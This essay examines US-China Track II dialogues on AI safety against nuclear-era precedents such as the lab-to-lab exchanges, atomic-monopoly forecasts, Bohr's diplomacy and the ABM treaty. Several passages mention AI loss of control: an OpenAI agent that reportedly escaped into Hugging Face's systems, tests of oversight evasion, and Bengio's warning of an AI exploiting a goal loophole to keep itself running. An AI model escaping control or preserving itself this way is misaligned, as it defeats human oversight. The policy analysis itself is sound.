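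A further danger is that a messenger is credible but wrong. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends inviting people who will engage constructively and are keen to work with others on safety. This is sensible advice for holding a productive meeting, but it means that each side meets the other's most cooperative experts, who may be quite unlike the people making the decisions. Samm Sacks told KPBS that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" in Track II talks. Her account is no doubt accurate, but people chosen for their willingness to talk will tend to express that feeling.

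If the true probability that the other side will show restraint is 0.5, but a sincere messenger persuades a government that it is 0.7, the government will hold back and get an average payoff of 2.0, when racing would have brought 2.5. Jervis, who wanted leaders to understand each other's fears, saw the same danger in British policy in the 1930s. British leaders had learned from the First World War how frightened states provoke each other, so they were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy "helped destroy Europe".

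### What a meeting can give away

People often conflate several versions of the objection that contact helps a rival. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a later brief from the same institute, distinguishes two of them.

Proliferation here means the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. Safety research can cause it. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, which is good for safety, but also more useful for nearly anything, including things a rival government might want. An American who explains how to do this well passes on both benefits.

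Unintended capabilities disclosure is the release, against a government's wishes, of information about how advanced its country's AI systems are. This can happen without anyone revealing a method. If a company researcher mentions that his colleagues have begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may guess that their newest model now poses that danger. Such information can help a rival target a weakness, and it may embolden a rival that had been cautious out of uncertainty.

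Retired general Jack Shanahan gave KPBS what may be a mild example from the Chinese side. He said he was hearing for the first time something like "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas". If Chinese participants are saying this, they are telling a former American general how they rate their own country's systems. It is unknown whether their government minds, and it may even want Americans to hear this.

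Guest and Williams sort possible topics by how likely each is to cause either problem:

| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and attempts to make a model misbehave | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased systems; government intentions |
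| International rules | New institutions, and "red lines" that no developer should cross | Private evidence about which abilities will appear next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold results; joint institutions | How companies protect the files that contain a trained model |
| Technical safety | Making AI systems interact safely, limiting their pursuit of power, detecting odd behaviour | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
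| Model evaluation | Standards for auditors; tests of whether a system can evade human oversight | Tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons |

The last row needs explaining. To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, testers coax it into doing so with clever instructions or extra training. Someone who learns the test also learns a good deal about how to bring out the ability. Guest and Williams think tests for whether a system can evade all human control are safer to share, because it is harder to imagine how a rival could turn such a system into a weapon against another country.

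In 2026 that distinction looks less clear. The OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing was both evading control and intruding on another company's computers. A test of an agent's ability to do the first will often also provide evidence of its ability to do the second. Guest and Williams anticipated part of this problem, warning that methods for testing whether a system can copy itself or act independently could also help people build more capable agents.

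Singer would similarly let the two governments use official talks to discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not to share specialised knowledge from fields such as biology or explain how their testers get a model to disclose sensitive data. He also wants the US government to prepare with the AI companies, which know best what could reveal sensitive information, while keeping in mind that they have their own interests.

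Even when topics are sorted by safety, sceptics have a good argument that the safer discussions may be less useful. Most of the safer topics are safe because people can discuss them using published information, which the other government can read at home and which seldom includes the hard-to-fake evidence that would change a decision. Guest and Williams admit this trade-off for several topics, where private findings would make the discussion more productive but also more likely to leak.

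Organisers can reduce the problem by banning technical specifics, choosing people who will respect the ban, and sticking to conceptual questions, as Guest and colleagues recommend. Some evidence, such as a test for loss of control that each side runs on its own models, is both convincing and fairly harmless, but this category may well be small.

Disclosure can also reduce the danger. A government that overestimates its rival may race against a programme that does not exist, and accurate information would give it less reason to race. Guest and Williams looked at mathematical models of technology races and found no general answer to whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In one model, it becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's progress. In a later model, this happens only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of finishing first. They conclude that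 national security is a stronger reason to worry about disclosure than its effect on racing.

The brief covers only what people put on the agenda. It leaves out espionage, including the possibility that attending makes a participant an easier target. Many security officials would worry about this most, so the brief can show that certain topics are safe to discuss but not that the meeting itself is safe.

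A method can also be used for purposes that the person sharing it did not intend. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a technique for blocking misuse could help block political speech. Guest and Williams advise working out in advance which kinds of "misuse" the other side would use the technique to prevent.

The last objection is that engagement gives Beijing prestige. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), both fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, describe a panel in the US Congress where two leading Chinese AI experts spoke by video about China's contributions to AI safety. Both experts were active in Beijing's governance efforts. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Beijing gains diplomatically from such engagement even if it is mostly for show. They worry more that if other countries adopt rules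 modelled on China's, Chinese products will already comply, while American companies will have to build a separate version, censor themselves or stay away.

The argument is serious, but it does not support avoiding contact. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to participate more in international discussions of AI rules, because staying out leaves those discussions to China. The reputational gain they describe also comes mostly from public appearances, so a closed meeting that publishes nothing offers much less of it.

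### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The best-known precedent for talks of this kind is the contact between Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s are a closer precedent for the fear of leaks.

The U.S.-China lab-to-lab exchanges, which ran from 1995 to 1998, were not Track II, because a government asked for them. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the programme to a request that Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, made to the Department of Energy in July 1994. The American participants came from the department's three weapons laboratories. Their main counterpart was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, one of two Chinese institutions that *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) lists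 as responsible for researching, developing and testing nuclear weapons. Both sides therefore had unusually sensitive secrets to keep from each other.

Both sides gained from the programme, so China also had reason to complain that contact helped a rival. The Americans offered expertise in tracking nuclear material and verifying compliance with arms control agreements. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, led the programme, which aimed to help China keep its weapons secure and to draw it further into international arms control. American visitors from a weapons laboratory and the Department of Energy saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later let the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

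The trouble came from Congress, which set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox in June 1998 to investigate whether China had acquired sensitive missile and space technology by launching American satellites. The committee did not take up the weapons laboratories until that October, according to CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report*. A censored version of its findings came out on 25 May 1999.

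The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on all of the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, a part of its report, describes a two-decade Chinese collection effort that used espionage, the study of unclassified publications, and "extensive interactions with scientists" from the weapons laboratories. The government cancelled the exchanges afterward.

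Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, rejected the suggestion that weapons scientists had been meeting without supervision. In a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique by Stanford scholars (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), he wrote that elaborate controls had protected secret information from the beginning, that the benefits to American security were only starting to arrive, and that the suspension set back arms control with China. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who examined the theft charges in the same critique, complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had alleged huge losses without weighing them against the benefits of scientific contact. Physics Today (1999) judged that both the press and the committee tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

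The critics had interests too. Di Capua worked at one of the laboratories under suspicion. Cox's office published a reply to Panofsky by Nicholas Rostow. The espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000, though he pleaded guilty to one count of illegally retaining defence information. None of this proves that China stole nothing. The critics' strongest argument is the narrower one that nobody showed the secrets got out through the exchanges.

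The dates support them on this. The committee described two decades of collection, but the formal exchanges lasted about three years, so most of what it alleged must have happened some other way or during earlier, looser visits. The committee also listed contact with scientists alongside espionage and published papers, without saying how much China had learned from each.

The effect of the cancellation is harder to assess. An account from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) credits collaboration with the United States for China's modern nuclear regulation, and reports better security for China's nuclear materials. But the account covers far more than three years of laboratory visits. Some technical cooperation on nuclear security continued under another agreement, as *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes. But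 in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the two countries to resume exchanges between their laboratories, beginning with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

The most worrying part of this story for AI is that the controls gave the exchanges little political protection. The exchanges had a government sponsor and, if Di Capua is right, strict rules from the start, but an accusation still ended them. Most AI scientists who meet their Chinese colleagues have weaker protection. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see such meetings as improper dealings with an adversary, which could damage the participants' careers and make their warnings easier to ignore. Officials may also see the meetings as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy.

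The fear of leaks applies less to AI than to nuclear weapons. Governments keep warhead designs secret, and hardly anyone else has them, whereas much AI research is public and companies hold most of the rest. The distillation that the Trump administration complained about works through access to the models' answers, so it needs no meeting. A rival with other ways of learning gains less from a conversation, though a careless remark by someone who knows an unreleased system could still be very useful.

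### Buying time

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies largely agrees that governments make the decisions, but he still thinks Track II talks are worthwhile. He believes they can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot supply the missing leadership. He told KPBS that they can also teach policy circles where the other side's red lines are and how it makes decisions.

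His own institution runs such talks, which gives him good reason to claim more for them than he does, so his account is more persuasive than most.

In the terms of the illustration, Kennedy's participants can improve a government's estimate of *p* and its understanding of the other side's payoffs, but they cannot choose restraint on its behalf. Any delay they secure is useful only if conditions improve in the meantime, for instance if scientists find a way to verify an agreement or a more willing leader takes office. Delay is also a greater problem with AI, because companies on both sides keep improving their systems. Participants in a dialogue on a border dispute can wait ten years for the right moment, but the subject of a dialogue on frontier AI may have changed after two.

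Other participants seem to agree that leaders have to go first. Sacks thought the best thing the two governments could do was signal, at a high level, that they needed to come together on AI safety. Sarah Beran said the National Committee was working out how to use "whatever the two presidents say together" to open its own next discussion. So at least some of the influence runs from governments to Track II, which counts against the view that the scholars set the agenda.

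In Beran's account of the military talks, ideas also flowed the other way, but they came from officials who already wanted to talk. Kennedy's view fits that case and the two years after Geneva, when unofficial AI dialogues continued and official ones did not. It also gives a reason to expect more from intermediaries now that Trump and Xi have agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. A case in which outsiders persuaded unwilling leaders to act would count against Kennedy's view.

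### Where the views part

Supporters, sceptics and people like Kennedy can accept all the arithmetic above and still disagree about the value of intermediaries, because they differ on three questions of fact.

One concern is whether scientists can foresee the dangers of AI, since they may know how a system works without knowing what it will do to the world. They can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt only if they are right about the dangers, or at least right more often than the officials they advise. Otherwise, a government that lowers its estimate of what a lead is worth on their advice may be making a mistake.

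People also disagree about the influence of these intermediaries, because a government that adopts an outsider's idea may already have had it in mind. Settling the question requires a case where someone can trace the idea to an official decision and give a reason to think the government would have decided differently without it.

Intermediaries may also lack independence from their governments. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer connections to their government, on average, than Americans have to theirs, which affects both what they can say and how others hear it. Such ties are usually criticized, but scholars need them to be able to say much about what the government will do. Listeners then have to ask whether a well-connected scholar is reporting the government's intentions or helping to carry them out.

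## Whether scientists foresee what officials miss

To foresee the consequences of a technology, someone has to predict at least what it will do and how soon, how governments will react, and which remedies leaders could agree on. Physicists ought to be good at judging bombs, and computer scientists at judging AI systems, but neither group obviously knows more than diplomats about what a rival government will do or accept.

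The atomic bomb is the best test available, because scientists and officials both predicted how many years the United States would be the only country that had one.

### The length of the atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first US test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the US government's wartime research, made a close estimate in September 1944, when they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

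Seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the secret Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, reached a similar figure the following June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that other countries might need three or four years after the first American demonstration to overcome the head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, argued in the same months that the Soviets would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, traces three more estimates that Groves gave between September and November 1945. He also traces the estimates of others who had worked on the bomb, including Leo Szilard, who sat on Franck's committee; the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz; and Arthur Compton, who had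 directed the Chicago laboratory.

| Forecaster | When | Estimate | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years after a demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves | September 1945 | About 10 years | 1955 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
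| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |

The scientists' forecasts were better than Groves's, but they were not reliable. Szilard endorsed Franck's figure in June and gave Congress a longer one in October. Compton told a reporter that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". At a security hearing six years later, he admitted that this had been a bad guess.

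Gordin noticed that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb, and that the longer estimates were less accurate. Groves knew, unlike most of the scientists, that the Americans and British controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, which American industrialists encouraged. According to War on the Rocks, James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like his company's, which separated uranium for bombs. He may have been right, but the first Soviet bomb didn't need such a plant because it used plutonium, which comes from reactors.

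In June 1948, fourteen months before the Soviets tested their bomb, Groves was still telling magazine readers that they would have needed a decade to build one even with the complete American blueprints.

Gordin doesn't give the physicists much credit for their shorter estimates. The obstacles Groves named, such as the lack of uranium and the ruined economy, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Nearly everybody left out how much hardship Stalin could force on his country to overcome them, and they also left out espionage. The Soviets had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, and Groves, who knew more about this than any other forecaster, seems not to have allowed for it.

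Bush and Conant do not fit Gordin's pattern well, since they had very wide access and still gave one of the shortest estimates. A better explanation may be that access makes forecasts worse when it leads a forecaster to focus on one obstacle.

The American intelligence estimates fit that explanation well. The analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. As they studied the question further, they moved towards the later date, and their estimates became more precise and less accurate, as *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) puts it. They last circulated their "most probable" date of mid-1953 five days before the Soviet test.

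Their mistake was to trust pre-war geological surveys, which showed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, provided evidence that the surveys were wrong. The works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists could use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The analysts worked out that it might be enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They noted that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but set the finding aside because by their own figures the Soviets did not have the ore.

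Franck's committee, also made up of scientists, had made a better judgement on the same question with less information. Its members did not know how much uranium the Soviets had found, but they thought it very unlikely that a country with a fifth of the earth's land would have no large deposits. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

How much forecasts of a Soviet bomb mattered depended on the policy. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported in 1945 that the best-qualified scientists, industrialists and officers expected the Soviets to need between four and twenty years. Robert Patterson thought that even twenty years was a reason to seek an agreement, because the American monopoly would end anyway. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* called the difference between four years and twenty much less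 important than whether the Soviets would be willing partners when they got the bomb. But Groves expected the monopoly to bring a long-term diplomatic advantage, and James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, hoped that it would make the Soviets more manageable. A better forecast would have weakened the case for their policy, which depended on the monopoly lasting, but would have made little difference to Stimson.

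### Predicting what governments would do

Franck and his colleagues began by saying that they did not presume to speak with authority on national or international policy, but they went on to make several political predictions, some of them very good.

The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first American demonstration of the bomb, and argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to persuade other countries that Washington sincerely wanted to abolish such weapons. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

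Their reasoning about delay was weaker. They argued that if the United States did not use the bomb, other countries would enter the race reluctantly because they would not know for certain that it worked. But Soviet physicists had started on the problem in the middle of the war, and Soviet spies were following the American work, so leaving the bomb unused would not have kept Stalin from getting one. The scientists lacked secret intelligence that they needed, though the officials above them were not making good use of it either.

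The committee also overrated the danger of a surprise attack. It thought a country with fewer bombs might be so afraid of being outgunned that it would hide bombs in American cities and set them all off at once. It saw no protection except to scatter the country's industry and the people of its large cities. The United States never did this, and no country has attacked it with nuclear weapons. The temptation to attack, which the committee thought might be "overwhelming", evidently was not, though that doesn't prove the fear was foolish.

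Even their technical foresight had limits. They wrote that in ten years' time a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb their colleagues tested in New Mexico five weeks later had roughly that force.

The Franck Report held that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal on nuclear weapons. Franck's committee thus assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a Stag Hunt, one of the games described earlier. The committee reasoned that the Soviet Union must fear destruction as much as the United States did, but it offered no evidence about what Stalin wanted.

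### Bohr and Churchill

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, tried harder than any other scientist to act on such foresight. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Americans and British had got with the atomic bomb. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, he was the first to see clearly that if they built it without telling their Soviet ally, a dangerous arms race would almost certainly follow.

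Niels Bohr wanted someone with President Franklin Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin about controlling atomic energy before the bomb was ready. In a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". Control would require countries to open their laboratories and factories to one another, and he thought no government would accept this unless all of them gained security in return.

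Bohr also suggested that scientists who knew each other across borders could make "preliminary and non-committal contact". Such contact is now called Track II diplomacy, a term Joseph Montville coined 37 years later. Bohr had such contacts himself. In the spring of 1944 he received a letter from Pyotr Kapitza, a Soviet physicist he knew well, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr sent a friendly reply that committed him to nothing.

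Oppenheimer described what happened next in lectures published in The New York Review of Books. Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas, and Roosevelt sent back encouragement for Bohr to take to London. Bohr met Churchill there that spring. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had done nothing to prepare him, and Churchill and Cherwell bickered while Bohr hardly managed to speak. On 22 May, Bohr followed up with a respectful report on the American project that also raised its consequences for international relations (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). Oppenheimer knew of no answer to Bohr's appeal.

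Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing in August. A few weeks later, Roosevelt met Churchill at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, and they signed a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), as the note is now titled, also records their order for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, since he had proposed a private approach to Stalin, not a public announcement.

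Churchill, like Bohr, foresaw competition over the bomb. He had told Bush that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the bomb for blackmail unless the Americans and British worked together. He wanted the two countries to keep a monopoly and use it to secure the peace. Bohr better predicted how long a monopoly could protect anyone, but their disagreement was over whether to inform a future rival or try to stay ahead of it.

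Bohr wrote that only responsible statesmen could judge what was politically possible, but he made his own, very hopeful judgment. In March 1945 he thought an understanding with the Soviets "could hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the consequences of refusing.

Nobody knows whether Bohr was right, because nobody made the approach he wanted. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, which Stalin already knew from his spies. Stimson, who had been more open to international control than most of his colleagues, left Potsdam doubting that any control organisation could work with a police state. Later negotiations at the United Nations failed. Bohr had warned that an approach made after the weapon was ready would look like coercion, which could explain the failure. He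 may well have been right about that, but it also means that the later talks can't be used to test his proposal.

He was worse at predicting how the technology would spread. According to Oppenheimer, he expected building a bomb to become easier for other countries than it did. Gordin notes that in almost eighty years no country has built one faster than the United States, which took three and a half years.

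### Forecasting records on AI

There is no public record of officials' AI forecasts like the one Groves left. Officials in Washington and Beijing make speeches about the speed of progress, but they rarely give a probability and a date for a particular event. So nobody can yet show that AI scientists have predicted better than the officials they advise.

The nearest substitute comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" spent months making and debating predictions. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events, so they are more like very good intelligence analysts than scientists. Some of the predictions could be checked in 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

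| Achievement by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists were less surprised than the generalists every time, which is some evidence that knowing the field helps. But they still thought each result was less likely than not, and the Olympiad result very unlikely. The four questions also concern the same wave of progress, so they are close to a single observation. Experts on the institute's 2026 panel appear to be underestimating progress too.

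The groups differed much more about the distant future. The median specialist in AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The institute found no relationship between how well people had predicted the next three years and how worried they were about the rest of the century, so short-term accuracy does not support the specialists' higher estimate. Forecasting extinction depends at least as much on judging what companies and governments will do as on the technical foresight needed to predict results on a mathematics test.

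### Who warned about loss of control, and when

Scientists in both countries warned about losing control of AI before their governments did. A small group of Chinese scientists were worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In 2020 Fang Bingxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship, wrote that AI systems could end up fighting humans if they came to defend a "right to survive". Computer scientists at Peking University called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves or their successors.

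*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects these statements and sets them beside American ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". He described an AI system that receives a goal implying it should keep itself running, then exploits a loophole in that goal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same committee that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes.

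The two governments took up the subject at about the same time:

- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered models able to evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It mentions "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced systems.
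- In 2024 China's main committee for cybersecurity standards told providers of generative AI to treat with caution any model that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.
- In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators asked congressional committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be.

In China, the warning came at least three years before the government endorsed anything similar. R. David Edelman's account of his recent conversations suggests why officials were slow. He says in Brookings' podcast that Americans have complained for fifteen or twenty years that technology moves faster than government, and that he now hears the same complaint from Beijing.

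But scientists who raise a concern early are not necessarily right. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that serious people in both countries hold these fears but not how many of their colleagues do. Governments also sometimes take up scientists' concerns for reasons other than agreement. Singer and his co-authors studied the network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They think the government probably backed it mainly to get a place in international discussions.

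About three years after Bengio's testimony, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems, which lends some support to his general warning. But that agent was still far from the system he described, which would act to preserve itself and which people might have only a few chances to correct.

### Disagreement among the scientists

In September 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The academics have no product to sell, and the company staff can see how much AI already contributes to AI research, so critics cannot dismiss the whole group as uninformed or commercially motivated.

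Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them about where the technology is going. He has argued for years that large language models, which power today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a machine to understand the physical world adequately or plan in it. He thinks fears that such systems will take over are misplaced.

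The two sides disagree about whether further progress with current methods will produce systems that can do AI research without people. If it will, an intelligence explosion is a practical concern for this decade. If another discovery is needed first, governments have more time, though nobody can say how much. Even if LeCun is right that language models are the wrong route, he could be wrong about the danger, because another kind of system might pose it.

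For an official, the disagreement among AI scientists resembles the advice that reached Truman in 1945. When experts say "between four and twenty years", a politician can plan for either number. Similarly, a government that wants to race can cite LeCun and one that wants to slow down can cite Bengio, both Turing Award winners.

### How much weight their forecasts deserve

The best reason to trust scientists is that they see results early. Franck's committee described its members as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger when the rest of mankind did not. In 1945, though, officials such as Groves and Stimson also knew about the bomb. Gordin points out that with AI the secrets are corporate. One would therefore expect scientists, especially those at the companies, to be further ahead of officials than they were with the bomb.

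Scientists also have more time than officials to look far ahead, but some officials have done so too. Patterson urged Truman to plan for the long term, not only for the next ten or twenty years.

Agreement between the two sides is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers favour cooperative guests and the scientists who fear losing control of AI are the most likely to accept. Inviting sceptics such as LeCun would reduce this bias, but the meetings would then produce fewer joint statements.

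Career interest also distorts forecasts, among scientists and officials alike. In the late 1940s the US Air Force, which would have delivered atomic bombs, expected the Soviets to have one soon. The Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected them to take longer. Gordin says that each service could find data to support what it already believed.

Most scientists lack access to secret intelligence. This seems to matter less for predicting the technology than officials think, given how badly Groves and the intelligence analysts did with such access. But it matters a good deal for predicting how a rival government will act. A scientist can know exactly what a model can do without knowing whether the Chinese military is using it or how Xi's advisers would respond to an American pause. Franck's committee made its worst mistakes on questions of this kind.

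Officials can learn more from scientists by asking exactly what they are predicting. Gordin found that Americans kept saying "five years" through the late 1940s, each time counting from the present. They meant different things by it, such as a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. "Loss of control" could be just as ambiguous, since it might mean an agent slipping out of a test or a system that nobody can ever shut down. The senators who wrote in 2024 conceded that there was no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. The tournament's questions avoided this problem because each named an event and a date, so it was possible to check both groups' forecasts about the Olympiad and find them wrong.

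## What scientists' contacts achieved in nuclear arms control

Scientists' foresight helps arms control only if someone in power acts on it, and Bohr could not get Churchill to act in 1944. Physicists who later talked to foreign colleagues claim more success. Their best claims concern the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the American seismic stations in Soviet Kazakhstan in 1986, and China's signing of the nuclear test ban in 1996. Most of the testimony comes from participants in the contacts, so it matters what else could explain each result.

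### Missile defence, 1964 to 1972

American physicists argued in the 1960s that building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming warheads, would speed up the arms race. Suppose one country has 200 missiles and its rival builds a defence that can stop 100. The first country can restore the threat by building 100 more or adding decoys. Both countries would then have spent a great deal and ended up where they began. A weak defence could also tempt its owner to strike first, because it might stop the few missiles the other side had left after the attack.

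The physicists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at and around the Pugwash conferences, private meetings begun in 1957 where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. In 1964 they proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later helped persuade their government.

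In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defence. Kosygin refused because he saw no sense in limiting defensive weapons before offensive ones. About a year later Moscow agreed to discuss limits on both, and in 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to defending two small sites.

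The scientists' own accounts differ on when the persuasion happened. In 1983, a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. Wolfgang Panofsky credited a group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist. But Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of American and Chinese scientists' talks on arms control, dates that group's discussions with Soviet scientists to the early 1970s, which would be too late to explain why Moscow agreed to negotiate. The accounts may describe stages of one long argument, but their disagreement over timing makes them weaker evidence that the scientists changed the Soviet government's mind.

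Some scientists also claimed too much credit. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to Wang, historians generally attribute that treaty to John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, who reconsidered the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Scholars have made a stronger case for the contacts' influence than the participants have. Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* (1999) draws on Russian archives and on interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. It concludes that foreign contacts were at times crucial in steering Soviet policy towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces the ideas behind the nuclear agreements to a community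 of scientists and strategists. If both are right, Americans worked out the theory at home and the private meetings helped it reach the Soviet Union.

Moscow also had reasons of its own to want a limit:

- **Cost.** The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and could not have stopped a large American attack.
- **Parity.** By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting second place.
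- **The American programme.** In 1967 Johnson decided to build a modest ABM system, which he justified by the threat from China. The Soviets could expect to lose a race in this technology against a richer country.
- **Leaders' interests.** Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon both wanted better relations.

Soviet experts could find the flaws in a missile defence without help from foreign physicists. Around 1980 a Soviet review rejected a scheme for orbiting interceptors as too costly and too vulnerable.

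These reasons explain why Moscow would accept some limit, but they explain less well why it dropped Kosygin's objection in principle and came to see missile defence as part of the problem. The scientists probably had the most influence on that change, and through it on how strict a treaty the Soviets wanted and how readily they pursued it. They are less likely to have decided whether there was a treaty at all, because Washington had been asking for one since Glassboro.

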